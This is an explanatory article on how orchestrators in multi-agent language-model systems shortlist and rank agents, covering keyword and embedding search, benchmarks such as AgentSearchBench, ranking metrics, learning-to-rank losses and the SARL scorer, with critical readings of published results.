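# How orchestrators in multi-agent LLM systems choose which agent or team to call, and how past runs shape the choice

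## What an orchestrator decides when it hands out work

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. Given instructions and tools, such as web search or a way to run code, it becomes an agent that can carry out a task over several steps, checking the outcome of each step before taking the next. Many current systems use several agents for one job. An orchestrator, usually also a language model, splits the request into subtasks and decides which agent handles each one.

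Suppose a clerk asks such a system to check the month's supplier invoices against the company's purchase orders and draft a letter to any supplier who overcharged. The orchestrator might split this into three subtasks: extract the line items from each scanned invoice (the goods or services billed, with quantities and prices), compare them with the orders, and write the letters. All the agents it may call make up its agent pool. Each has an agent description, a text or structured record in which the agent's provider states what it can do. For the comparison, the orchestrator might call an agent team, a small set of connected agents that it treats as one unit. One agent in the team could look up the orders and pass them to another that checks the arithmetic.

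The run leaves a calling tree, a record of which agent or tool called which, with the orchestrator at its root. If the extraction agent called a text-recognition tool twice because the first attempt failed, both calls appear below that agent in the tree. The execution history consists of such calls from many runs, stored with their outcomes. Song and Zhao (2026), in *Learning to Recommend Multi-Agent Subgraphs from Calling Trees*, argue that the tree shape matters because a flat list of calls doesn't show which agents worked together and under whose direction.

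### Four decisions

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, write the orchestrator's options down as a set of actions. It can act on the environment itself (run a command, open a web page), delegate a subtask to an agent, or finish and return an answer. A good policy maximises the expected value of

success − λ × cost

where success is 1 or 0, cost may cover tokens, tool calls, time or money, and λ sets how much success the operator would give up to save a unit of cost. Four practical decisions sit inside this formula.

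One decision is whether to delegate at all. OpenAI's guide *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with a single agent whenever they can, because every split adds prompts, records to inspect and points that need approval, and may not improve the work. Ruan and colleagues designed an orchestrator that cannot act on its environment, so it must delegate everything it does not answer itself.

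The orchestrator also decides which agent to call. It usually picks from an existing pool, but in the system of Ruan and colleagues it builds a new agent for each subtask by choosing four parts: an instruction, a context (the information the agent sees), a set of tools and a base model.

The orchestrator must also decide whether to call one agent or a team. Song and Zhao treat these as two versions of one problem, where the candidates are either single agents or small connected groups, each with its own score. A group needs its own score because agents that do well alone can work badly together, as when the extraction agent writes dates in a format that the comparison agent misreads.

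Finally, an orchestrator has to decide what to do when the result is poor. In the "magentic" pattern of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, a manager agent draws up a plan, selects an agent for each subtask, assesses progress after each round, and plans again if the work has stalled. The developer sets the limits; Microsoft's sample code allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. The pattern became stable in July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), but the documentation still warns that its performance is untested outside the four-agent research system it came from. If the system stores the manager's assessments, it can also use them as evidence about the agents in the next run.

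### How current frameworks pick an agent

In the common default, the framework puts the name and a short description of every available agent into the orchestrator's prompt. The language model then writes a function call that names one agent, and ordinary software starts that agent.

Claude Code, a coding assistant from Anthropic, follows this pattern closely. A developer defines a subagent in a text file whose only required fields are a name and a description. The model, Claude, decides when to delegate based on the user's request, the subagent's description and the current context. Because the description affects this decision, Anthropic suggests adding a phrase such as "use proactively" to make delegation more likely. Users can also choose a subagent themselves by naming it in the request.

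In OpenAI's toolkit, agents appear to the model as tools. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of a refund agent whose tool is named transfer_to_refund_agent. Calling this tool hands the conversation to the refund agent, which by default receives everything said so far. Developers who want the original agent to stay responsible for the answer can instead expose the specialist as an ordinary tool that returns a result. Either way, OpenAI recommends giving each specialist a narrow job and a short, concrete description.

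Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) works much the same way. *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK* describes a single transfer function that the model calls with an agent's name, and tells developers to write distinct agent descriptions so that the model can choose well. Google's *Build collaborative agent teams* explains that version 2.0 generates a separate delegation tool for each subagent. An agent in "task" mode can ask the user clarifying questions, and control returns to the coordinator automatically when the agent finishes.

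Developers using Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for delegating work between agents built by different organisations, may not know the agents in advance. Each agent therefore publishes an Agent Card, a structured file at a fixed web address that lists its identity, skills, connection details and login requirements. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that a routing agent reads the skills field when deciding whether to send work, and calls the field's list of examples "closer to product copy than to documentation". The schema in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines skills as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", a likelihood that the provider estimates itself.

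None of these defaults relies much on an agent's track record. An earlier failure may still be in the conversation, where the model can take it into account. But Anthropic's list of what Claude considers doesn't include how often a subagent has succeeded, and the card's skills field lists claimed abilities but not past results.

### Why this strains as the pool grows

When an orchestrator has a handful of specialists with clearly separate jobs, reading every description works well. Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca (2026), in *SSR*, tested this approach on a synthetic pool of agents with 250 requests, each written to fit exactly one agent. gpt-4o-mini chose correctly every time with 10 agents and with 100, and 97.6% of the time with 1,000.

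The prompt grew with the number of agents, averaging 771 tokens (words or pieces of words) with 10 agents, 6,481 with 100 and 63,645 with 1,000. Between 10 and 1,000 agents, the estimated cost of one choice rose about eightyfold, to just under one US cent, and the time rose from 0.7 to 2.6 seconds. The cost and delay recur with every subtask the orchestrator hands out, although the cost estimate assumes fixed prices with no discount for repeated text. In a second experiment, which used text passages in place of agents, a catalogue of 5,000 entries came to an estimated 447,761 tokens, and all 200 calls failed because the prompt was too long for the model. A model that accepts longer prompts could handle a larger catalogue, but the prompt would still grow with the number of agents.

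Anthropic's Claude Code has the same problem at a smaller scale. It warns the user at startup when the combined descriptions of custom subagents pass 15,000 tokens. At about 64 tokens per agent, as in the synthetic pool, the warning would appear at around 235 subagents, and sooner with longer descriptions.

Overlap between agents is the harder problem, because a longer prompt doesn't help. As more providers publish agents for the same job, several will look equally relevant. Song and Zhao note that these agents can still differ in reliability, speed, cost, interface quirks, safety constraints, and how well they cooperate with the other agents in the system. The synthetic pool could not show the effects of overlap because its designers gave every request a single right answer.

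For *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) collected 9,759 agents from public platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store. They ran the 20 most promising candidates on each test task and had a language model grade the responses from 1 to 5, counting 4 or more as success. Many tasks had several successful agents, and how closely an agent's description matched the task only weakly predicted whether it would succeed. The language model's grades can be wrong, but they are based on what the agents did.

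Choosing an agent is harder than choosing a tool. A tool usually performs one specified operation, and its documentation lists its inputs and outputs. An agent decides for itself which steps to take, so its ability on a task is hard to judge without watching it try. Ghumare explains that under A2A the caller sees the agent's card and the progress of the task, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Providers also update their agents on their own schedules, so a record of past runs may describe a version that no longer exists.

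Choosing a base model is an even narrower decision, because the model is only one part of an agent. Ruan and colleagues ran several agent systems on GAIA, a test of practical questions that require several steps of reasoning and tool use. Every system used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, but their first-attempt accuracy ranged from 49% to 80%. A published score for the model would have been little help to an orchestrator choosing among those systems.

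### Scoring a ranked list

Studies of this choice mostly report three measures, and a short example shows how they differ. Suppose exactly three agents in the pool, Q, R and T, suit a subtask, and a search returns the list P, Q, R.

Recall is the share of suitable agents that the search finds. Here it found two of three, so recall is 0.67. If each subtask has only one correct agent, recall over many subtasks is the share of subtasks for which the list contains that agent. Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues use a looser version, "candidate recall", which counts a search as successful if at least one suitable entry reaches the list, so the same search would score 1.

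Top-1 accuracy is how often the first-ranked candidate is correct. P is ranked first here but is unsuitable, so this list scores 0 regardless of the other candidates.

NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, takes the order of the whole list into account. Each candidate has a grade g, in the simplest case 1 if it is suitable and 0 if it is not, and the grade counts for less the lower the candidate stands:

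DCG = sum over positions i of gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

The weights for the first three positions are 1, 0.63 and 0.5, so the list P, Q, R has a DCG of 0 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13. A perfect list of three would hold Q, R and T and have a DCG of 2.13. NDCG is the first score divided by the second, 1.13 / 2.13 = 0.53. Moving P to the end gives Q, R, P and raises NDCG to 1.63 / 2.13 = 0.77. Top-1 accuracy rises from 0 to 1, while recall stays at 0.67 because the list still holds the same agents. If agents can be partly suitable, g takes values between 0 and 1, and some authors use 2ᵍ − 1 instead of g to reward the best candidates more strongly.

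A system that searches for candidates and then chooses among them can fail at either step. From a pool of 5,000 text passages, the search method of Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues shortlisted at least one relevant passage in 95% of cases. The model then picked a relevant passage from the shortlist in about 93% of those cases, so the whole system was right 88.5% of the time. With the same search method, a better model could have raised that figure to 95% at most.

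### Four agents and one invoice

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. The orchestrator in the accounts department needs an agent to extract the line items from a scanned invoice, and four agents in its pool offer to do it. Description similarity measures how closely the text of an agent's description matches that of the subtask.

| Agent | Description similarity | Past runs | Successes | Raw success rate |
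|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| B | 0.78 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| C | 0.76 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| D | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | none |

An orchestrator that chooses by similarity alone picks A, which has failed in eight of its twenty runs. One that chooses by raw success rate picks B, whose perfect score comes from only two runs, and it cannot rank D at all. A cautious builder might discount B's score because it rests on so few runs, but the size of the discount depends on how the builder estimates reliability from small samples. The order of the steps also matters, because a similarity search that kept only three candidates would keep A, D and B, and drop C before the orchestrator considered its fifty runs.

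## Shortlisting agents from their descriptions

A shortlist is the small set of candidates kept from the pool by a first search that takes little compute. The invoice orchestrator could lose agent C at this step. *Cartograph* (2026) describes a search system for tools from several operators, and treats recall as the measure that matters at this stage because an agent "cannot select a tool it never sees".

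### From a subtask to a list of candidates

Keyword matching is the oldest method. Before any request arrives, a program goes through all the agent descriptions and builds an inverted index, which works like the index at the back of a book: each word points to the agents whose descriptions contain it. When a subtask comes in, the program looks up the subtask's words and scores only the agents it finds there. SSR, the search method that Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues designed, adds up a weight for every word or two-word phrase that the subtask and the description share. Rare words count for more:

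weight of a word = ln((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1

N is the number of agents in the pool, and n is the number whose descriptions contain the word. In a pool of 1,000 agents, "invoice" might appear in 9 descriptions and have a weight of 5.6, while "data" might appear in 499 and have a weight of 1.7. BM25, the standard keyword formula, also accounts for how often a word occurs in a description and how long the description is.

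The index makes searching large collections much faster. On 8.8 million text passages, SSR took about 70 seconds per search when it scored every passage. With the index, it scored about 3% of them, took 0.94 seconds and returned the same top results.

Keyword search fails when two texts use different words for the same thing. A subtask about "bills" shares no keyword with a description that mentions only "invoices". Embedding search is meant to find such matches. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes a vector for each agent in advance, then computes one for each subtask and keeps the agents whose vectors are closest to it. Comparing vectors takes very little compute. With 1,000 agents and 768 numbers per vector, a full search takes fewer than a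 million multiplications. Engineers call keyword search "sparse" because it represents a text as a vector with one place for every word in the vocabulary, and almost all of those places are zero. They call embedding search "dense". Many systems combine the two scores in a hybrid search.

General-purpose embedding models have seen few agent descriptions, and training them on more can help them match requests to agents. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Embedding Models for Agent Capability Retrieval*, trained three such models on pairs of requests and matching agents, then tested them on two catalogues absent from the training data. On 59 agents from a public marketplace, Top-1 accuracy rose from 72% to 78% for the best model and from 50% to 64% for the weakest. On 50 reusable instruction packages, the best model's accuracy rose from 67% to 77%. These figures measure agreement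 with labels, since nobody ran the agents to check whether they could do the work.

The most careful method is to have a language model read the candidates' descriptions. It can detect, for example, that an agent accepts only typed documents when the subtask involves scans. But with M agents and an average of L tokens per description, the prompt holds about M × L tokens. For a shortlist of k candidates, *Toollery* (2026) gives the figure as k × L, which doesn't grow with the pool if k is fixed.

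| Method | Work in advance | Work for each subtask | Effect of a larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Build the index | Look up a few words, score the matching agents | More matches to score for common words |
| Embedding search | Compute one vector per agent | Compute one vector, compare it with the others | More comparisons, each very cheap |
| Language model reads the whole pool | None | Read M descriptions | Cost rises in proportion |
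| Language model reads a shortlist | Whatever the search needs | Search, then read k descriptions | Almost none in the reading step |

Most designs search first, then let a language model reorder or choose from the results. *From Intent to Execution* (Athrey, Pishehvar and colleagues, 2026) measured both steps on a benchmark of 199 tools. A hybrid search ranked the right tool first for 63% of requests. Reordering by gpt-4o raised this to about 74%, but the share of requests with the right tool among the first five fell from 87% to 82%. Reordering therefore suits a system that calls the first candidate, but can hurt one that passes five candidates to a further step, such as a check of each candidate's past results.

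### What a shortlist saves

Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues measured the savings on SSR-AgentBench, their synthetic pool of 850 basic agent cards and 150 "capability twins". Each twin copies the field and speciality of a basic agent but differs in operational details. The orchestrator received either the whole pool or the ten cards that SSR ranked highest.

With the shortlist, the prompt stayed at about 770 tokens at every pool size. At 1,000 agents, this was 98.8% fewer tokens than with the full catalogue. The estimated cost per choice fell by the same proportion, to about a hundredth of a US cent, and the delay fell by 71%, to 0.77 seconds. SSR shortlisted the right agent every time, and gpt-4o-mini always picked it.

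The perfect recall probably overstates how well the shortlist would work with real agents. A program generated the cards, and the requests came from the same capability profiles, so the two probably share more vocabulary than a real request and a real provider's card would. Another test used text passages and real search queries, with a shortlist of up to 20 entries. Reading the full catalogue gave the right answer 100% of the time with 100 passages and 99% with 500, compared with 98% and 97% for SSR. With 1,000 passages, the two were nearly equal, at 95.5% for the full catalogue and 96% for SSR. For a builder with a few hundred agents, a shortlist is therefore faster and cheaper but may be slightly less accurate.

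SSR's scoring also contributed little to the gain. BM25 produced equally short prompts and was right 89.5% of the time with 5,000 passages, against 88.5% for SSR, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the full collection of 8.8 million passages, BM25 was clearly better, with a recall of 0.39 in the first ten results, against 0.34 for SSR. SSR's remaining advantage is that a developer can see which words produced each score.

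### How long the list should be

A longer list is more likely to contain the right agent, but it also gives the language model more wrong ones to choose from. In an experiment in *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), lists of 100 search results almost always contained a relevant item. However, the model's accuracy was 10 to 16 percentage points lower than with shorter lists, and token costs were ten times higher.

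Returns from longer shortlists also diminish quickly. When Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues raised the limit from 20 to 50 candidates in a pool of 5,000 passages, recall rose by only 1.8 percentage points while the average list grew from 18 to 41 entries.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, let the length vary from request to request. They score a search by how far it beats a random list of the same length:

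bits over random = log₂(observed success rate / success rate of a random list)

If only one of 500 tools is right, a random list of three has a 3 in 500 chance of including it. A search that always includes it in a list of three therefore scores log₂(500/3), or 7.4 bits. A search that needs a list of 100 to always include it scores only 2.3 bits. Repantis and colleagues used this measure to train a small program that goes down the ranked list of tools one at a time and decides when to stop.

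With 370 tools ranked by keyword, the program's lists averaged 7.4 tools and contained the right one 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50. With a better, embedding-based ranking of the same tools, the reward led the program to stop too early. Its lists averaged 1.4 tools and contained the right one only 85% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a fixed list of five.

Shorter lists helped the model choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from the variable lists and 87.1% of the time from lists of five. Shortening the list is worthwhile only if this gain outweighs the loss from removing right candidates. In the invoice example, all four similarity scores lie between 0.76 and 0.82, so there is no natural place to cut. Keeping all four agents would use a few dozen extra tokens and keep C on the list.

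### Indexing agents together with their tools

An agent's most relevant ability may come from one of its tools. An "accounts-payable assistant" might have a tool that reads tables from scanned pages, but a search for "scanned tables" could miss the agent if the index holds only agent descriptions. Searching an index of tools alone finds the tool but not the login details, access rules and companion tools that come with the agent.

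Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2025), in *Tool-to-Agent Retrieval*, put both in one index. The search has four steps:

1. Every agent and every tool gets its own entry, and each tool's entry names the agent that owns it.
2. The search ranks all entries by similarity to the subtask and keeps many more than the number of agents it needs.
3. A program moves down this list. At an agent's entry it adds that agent to the shortlist, and at a tool's entry it adds the tool's owner, unless the agent is already there.
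4. The program stops when the shortlist is full.

Lumer and colleagues tested the method on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 questions, 70 servers and 527 tools. A server is a bundle of tools that a language model can use through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They treated each server as an agent. The benchmark's annotations break each question into steps, 2.7 on average, and list the right tools and servers. The researchers searched separately for each step.

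The joint index reached a recall of 0.83 in the first five results, compared with 0.74 for ScaleMCP and 0.70 for MCPZero, the two strongest earlier methods. Recall for the first result was 0.61, compared with 0.49 and 0.44. The joint index beat MCPZero with all eight embedding models that Lumer and colleagues tried. About 39% of the retrieved entries were agents, so most matches came through a tool.

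The abstract reports gains over earlier methods of 19.4% for recall and 17.7% for NDCG, but the list of contributions swaps the two figures. The published scores show a 12% gain in recall over ScaleMCP, the stronger rival on that measure. That is still a useful improvement for a change that needs no training, but the test has only 95 questions and measures agreement with the annotations, not whether the chosen server completed the step.

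*Agent-as-a-Graph* (Nizar, Lumer and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same team, gives agents and tools different weights. It scores each entry by dividing its weight by the sum of its rank and a constant. The best setting, 1.5 for agents and 1 for tools, raised recall in the first five results from 0.83 to 0.85. A weight of 3 lowered it to 0.76. With the usual constant of 60, even a weight of 1.5 moves every agent entry in the first 31 places ahead of all the tools. Recall for the first result was 0.53, lower than in the earlier paper.

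### Retrieving an agent or generating a new one

An orchestrator can also write a new agent for each request, as the system of Ruan and colleagues does. Belov, Kovtun and colleagues (2026) compared this with searching a library of ready-made agents in *LLM Agents Factory*. To build the library, they combined 691 Wikipedia subject categories with 40 roles, such as planner or verifier, and had a language model write up to five profiles for each sensible pair. About 20,000 profiles remained after they removed duplicates and faulty entries. An embedding search finds the profile closest to the request, and the system adds it to the instructions of a fixed model, GPT-OSS 120B.

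The comparison used three benchmarks: MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects; BIG-bench, a broad collection of reasoning and language tasks; and BIG-bench Hard, a selection of BIG-bench's hardest tasks. Belov and colleagues used AutoGen, a toolkit for multi-agent systems, for the generated agents.

| Accuracy | No agent profile | Generated profile | Retrieved profile |
|---|---|---|---|
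| MMLU | 81.9% | 80.9% | 82.3% |
| BIG-bench | 84.7% | 83.4% | 85.6% |
| BIG-bench Hard | 68.5% | 64.9% | 68.5% |

Retrieval beat generation on all three benchmarks, used about a third of the tokens and was two to four times as fast. But generated profiles were a weak baseline, since they did worse than no profile. Retrieval gained between 0 and 0.9 percentage points over using no profile. On MMLU, the 0.4-point gain is about eight questions out of 2,070, and the gap would have to exceed two points to be significant in an ordinary two-sample test. Belov and colleagues also reported the best setting of each method on each benchmark, which favours methods with more settings to try.

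The result supports storing useful profiles instead of writing new ones. It is weaker evidence about choosing among agents that really differ, because every profile ran on the same model and the questions didn't require long sequences of actions.

### Testing the search by running the agents

All the comparisons of search methods above relied on labels fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues instead ran real agents for AgentSearchBench, which tests how well a search finds agents that succeed. Of its 9,759 agents, 7,867 have an interface that lets programs call them.

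The benchmark contains 2,952 executable queries and 259 task descriptions. The queries are concrete requests, such as making a mind map of a particular article in *Nature*, and 500 of them combine two to four subtasks that may need different agents. The descriptions state broader goals, such as "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources", which no agent can carry out as they stand. Wu and colleagues linked each description to about ten executable queries and scored each agent by the share of those queries it solved. They collected 66,740 runs in total.

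A language model wrote the queries from the agents' documentation, and Wu and colleagues removed those that every agent or no agent could solve. To check the language model that graded the answers, three human annotators judged 500 answers as successes or failures, and their judgments matched the model's in 96.67% of cases.

The table shows how some of the 13 search methods did, with scores out of 100.

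| Search method | Executable queries | Task descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ToolRet, an embedding model trained on tools | 37.52 | 21.15 |
| BM25, keyword search | 32.41 | 16.35 |
| BGE-Large, a general embedding model | 31.78 | 23.08 |
| Qwen-Embedding 8B, a much larger embedding model | 25.25 | 20.67 |

Wu and colleagues label these scores NDCG@5, the NDCG of the first five results. The best scores in each column are 37.52 and 23.08. The NDCG@5 label is almost certainly wrong, because every method's score is identical to its precision (the share of retrieved agents that are suitable) in the neighbouring column. The two measures must agree when only the first result counts, but would hardly ever agree over five results. The precision and recall figures also fit together only if the columns labelled 5, 10 and 20 stand for the first 1, 5 and 20 results, the cut-offs that the appendix uses for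 executable queries.

On this reading, the best method put a successful agent first for about 38% of the queries and 23% of the task descriptions. The best true NDCG@5 scores were 31.73 and 20.08, respectively. On either reading, description search often ranks an unsuitable agent first, and does so more often when the request is vague.

The test can also miss good agents. For each query, Wu and colleagues ran only the 20 agents that ranked highest in a mixture of BM25, BGE and ToolRet, so any other agent got no credit, even if it would have succeeded. Capable agents with poor descriptions are the most likely to be left out, and they would show the largest gap between description and performance. The procedure also favours the three methods used to pick the candidates, all of which finished among the top four on executable queries. A method such as Qwen-Embedding may have found good agents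 that were not among the 20 run.

Real requests were harder still. Wu and colleagues took 200 queries from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and from a benchmark of financial research tasks. BGE-Large's NDCG@5 was 19.1 on the first and 16.6 on the second, compared with 33.0 on the synthetic single-agent queries. Part of the drop may come from the agent pool, which isn't guaranteed to include an agent that can answer such questions.

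### Why completeness is almost zero

For tasks with several parts, Wu and colleagues also report completeness. A shortlist is complete if, for every part, it contains at least one agent that succeeded on it. Different agents may cover different parts. With M parts, the score for one task is

completeness = 1 if the shortlist contains a successful agent for each of the M parts, and 0 otherwise

When there is only one part, a shortlist is complete if it contains any suitable agent. The best method's first 20 results were complete for 57.53% of executable queries, but no method exceeded 3.37% for task descriptions.

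Much of this drop follows from how the score is defined. A task description has about ten parts, and a shortlist that misses any one of them scores zero. If a shortlist had a 70% chance of covering each part, and the chances were independent, it would cover all ten only 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of the time. Agents that nobody ran lower the score further. The result can therefore be near zero even when shortlists cover most of a task. This result matters most for an orchestrator that plans to use one shortlist for a whole project. An orchestrator that searches again for each subtask, as in Lumer and colleagues' work, has the easier problem of covering one part at a time.

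### More text, reordering and trial runs

Thin descriptions might explain some of the poor results, so Wu and colleagues added usage examples to the index. They report that most methods improved, but in their tables for task descriptions, NDCG over the first 20 results rose for five of the 12 methods that appear in both tables and fell for seven. BGE-Large rose from 16.1 to 17.1, while ToolRet fell from 17.2 to 13.4. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a name and short description worked about as well as the full documentation, with Top-1 accuracy of 51% and 50% respectively. Extra text seems to help more reliably when each tool has its own entry, as in the joint index, than when it makes one entry longer. No index can fix every problem with descriptions, since a provider may also write a deliberately false one.

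In the next test, each method had to reorder the 20 agents that had done best in the runs, based on their descriptions. Because all of these candidates were fairly good, even a random order had an NDCG@5 of 50.98 on executable queries and 48.27 on task descriptions. GPT-5.2 scored highest on both, with 64.57 and 64.66. Most methods clearly beat random order, though one small model fell slightly below it on executable queries.

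The methods did much worse on completeness. Five agents picked at random from the 20 covered every part of an executable query 61% of the time, and only one of the eleven reordering methods did better, at 62.5%. The published percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 queries and a lead of three queries. When the methods could also read usage examples, random order scored 66.5% and the best method 62%. Ranking by resemblance may fill the top places with agents that are good at the same part of the task, whereas a random selection is more varied.

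The standard for these rankings also gives an agent reduced credit, for example half, when it succeeds at something its documentation does not mention. Wu and colleagues regard such successes as less dependable, which is reasonable if a builder wants predictable agents. But the discount makes descriptions look like a better guide to performance than they would if the standard were based on the runs alone.

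Finally, Wu and colleagues tried probing, which gives the candidate agents small trial tasks written by a language model. The scores of the agents' answers become additional evidence for the ranking. They tested it on 100 task descriptions with four reordering methods.

| Reordering method | NDCG@5 without probing | NDCG@5 with probing | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Reranker v2 | 57.93 | 58.16 | +0.40% |
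| Tool-Rank 8B | 60.82 | 61.71 | +1.46% |
| Qwen Reranker 4B | 60.96 | 61.91 | +1.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.25 | 59.60 | −2.69% |

The gains are too small to support Wu and colleagues' claim that even limited probing can "substantially improve ranking quality". The largest is less than one point on a scale of 100, and GPT-5.2, the best method without probing, lost 1.65 points. Over the first ten results, all four methods improved, but by no more than 0.66%. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of these changes may be noise.

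Probing worked better when the candidates' answers to a trial task differed in quality. If every agent passes, the trial uses one run per candidate without changing the ranking. An orchestrator could therefore run trials only on tasks hard enough to distinguish the agents, such as reading a blurred invoice with a table that spans two pages.

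## Ranking the shortlist with a learned scorer

After a search, the orchestrator still has to rank a handful of plausible agents. The reordering tests by Wu and colleagues showed that descriptions help with this but are not enough on their own. A builder who keeps records of past runs can use them as further evidence, and needs a rule for combining them with the descriptions.

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. For the scanned invoice, suppose the builder gives description similarity and raw success rate equal weight:

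score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × success rate

| Agent | Similarity | Raw success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.80 | none | none |

B ranks first because of a 100% success rate over two runs. Other positive weights would not put C ahead, because B has both higher similarity and a higher success rate, so the builder has to correct B's success rate before computing the score. D's rank depends on the value the builder uses for its missing success rate. With a rate of zero, D scores 0.40 and ranks last, while with a perfect rate it scores 0.90 and ranks first.

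Even with equal weights, the success rates almost entirely determine the ranking, because they differ by up to 0.40 and the similarities by only 0.06. A falls behind C when the success rate has more than a sixth of the total weight. Learning to rank fits such weights to examples instead of relying on guesses.

### Fitting a scorer to examples

Web search engines have used learning to rank since the 2000s. When the method is used to choose agents, each training example is a subtask with a list of candidates. Each candidate has features, which are numbers such as similarity or success rate, and a label that records how good a choice it was. A scoring function turns the features into a score, and the system sorts the candidates by score. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and training adjusts the scoring function's weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

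*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman et al., 2022) divides the losses into pointwise, pairwise and listwise. To see the difference, suppose that A, B and C all processed the same invoice and only C got every line right. C then has the label 1, and A and B have the label 0.

A pointwise loss looks at one candidate at a time. It squeezes the score s into the range from 0 to 1 with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), reads the result as a predicted chance of success, and compares it with the label y:

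loss = −y ln σ(s) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(s))

C's score of 0.83 becomes a 70% chance of success, and since C succeeded, its loss is 0.36. A's score of 0.71 becomes a 67% chance, but A failed, so its loss is 1.11.

A pairwise loss takes two candidates with different labels and depends only on the gap between their scores:

loss = −ln σ(score of the better one − score of the worse one)

C leads A by 0.12, which gives a loss of 0.63. It trails B by 0.06, which gives 0.72.

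A listwise loss takes the whole list at once. Softmax cross-entropy, a popular choice, first turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum over all candidates j of exp(sⱼ))

loss = −(sum over i of yᵢ ln pᵢ) / (sum over i of yᵢ)

Here the shares are 0.30 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.34 for C. Only C has the label 1, so the loss is −ln 0.34, or 1.08. Training can lower the loss only by raising C's score relative to the others. For labels with several grades, *Self-Attentive Document Interaction Networks for Permutation Equivariant Ranking* (2019) recommends a loss that approximates NDCG. Training needs a measure that changes smoothly, but NDCG depends on the candidates' ranks, which jump when two scores cross.

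Pairwise and listwise losses don't tie scores to real chances of success, because adding 5 to every score changes neither the differences between scores nor each candidate's softmax share. Bai and colleagues measured the effect on Web30K, a public collection of 31,531 search queries. Pointwise and softmax training ranked results about equally well, with an NDCG over the first ten results of 0.463 and 0.458. But when the researchers read the scores as probabilities, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was 0.12 for pointwise training and 0.55 for softmax.

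An orchestrator needs calibrated probabilities if it weighs expected success against cost, or refuses to delegate when no agent looks good enough. If it always calls the first-ranked agent, the ranking is enough. The builder can get probabilities by fitting a curve that converts the scores after training, or by training with a pointwise and a listwise loss together. Bai and colleagues showed that different scores minimise the usual versions of these two losses. They therefore computed the listwise shares from σ(s) instead of exp(s), so that the same scores minimise both. YouTube's search engine now uses this method.

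### The four parts of SARL's score

Song and Zhao apply learning to rank to the choice of an agent in a method called SARL, short for single-agent recommendation learning. A search first draws up a shortlist for the subtask. A scorer then rates each candidate, and the orchestrator calls the one with the highest score:

score = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × history + w₃ × cooperation + w₄ × structure

Song and Zhao fit the weights with the softmax loss and a penalty on large weights. Their version for teams is called ASRL. Because the score is a weighted sum, a developer can see which feature put one agent ahead of another. For single agents, though, the formulas contain less than the feature names imply.

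| Feature | How SARL computes it for a single agent |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Similarity between the embeddings of the subtask and the agent's description |
| History | A number from 0 to 1, based on past usage or success rates |
| Cooperation | Overlap in words and embeddings between the subtask and the agent's name and tags |
| Structure | A number from 0 to 1, based on the candidate's graph: its nodes, edges, depth, branching and distinct tools |

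The cooperation feature is a second measure of text similarity and doesn't measure how well an agent works with others. The structure feature probably doesn't affect how single agents are ranked. If the graph is the candidate's own, a single agent is one node with no edges, so every candidate gets the same value. The ranking of single agents would then depend only on text similarity and history. In their main text, Song and Zhao describe both features as depending on the calling tree, but the formulas in their appendix don't include it.

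Song and Zhao also define history loosely, as "historical usage statistics or empirical success rates", and the two measures can favour different agents. In the invoice example, C has the most runs, at 50, but B has the highest raw success rate. They give no correction for small samples and no default for an agent that has never run. An agent's history score is also the same for every subtask, so a good record in translation would earn it the same bonus on a subtask that involves reading invoices.

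### SARL against simpler methods

Song and Zhao converted eight public datasets into calling trees with 63,905 calls in total. Most of the candidates are tools, such as a function that looks up a patient's record, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents. The table shows Top-1 accuracy in per cent on five of the six moderate-sized datasets. A choice counts as correct if it matches the recorded tool. "Language model alone" means GPT-4o chose directly from all the candidates.

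| Dataset | Tools | Embedding search alone | Embedding search and scorer | Language model alone | SARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-data_protocol | 83 | 40.0 | 34.21 | 70.50 | 79.85 |
| GTA | 14 | 97.2 | 97.13 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| MCPToolBench++ | 87 | 66.5 | 45.81 | 76.70 | 77.57 |
| MedAgentBench | 8 | 86.4 | 71.32 | 99.00 | 84.73 |
| TRAIL | 9 | 96.1 | 94.74 | 96.14 | 98.15 |

When it reranked the results of an embedding search, the scorer lowered accuracy on all five datasets, by as much as 20.7 points on MCPToolBench++. This is strange because similarity is one of the scorer's features, so setting its other weights to zero would preserve the embedding search's order and accuracy.

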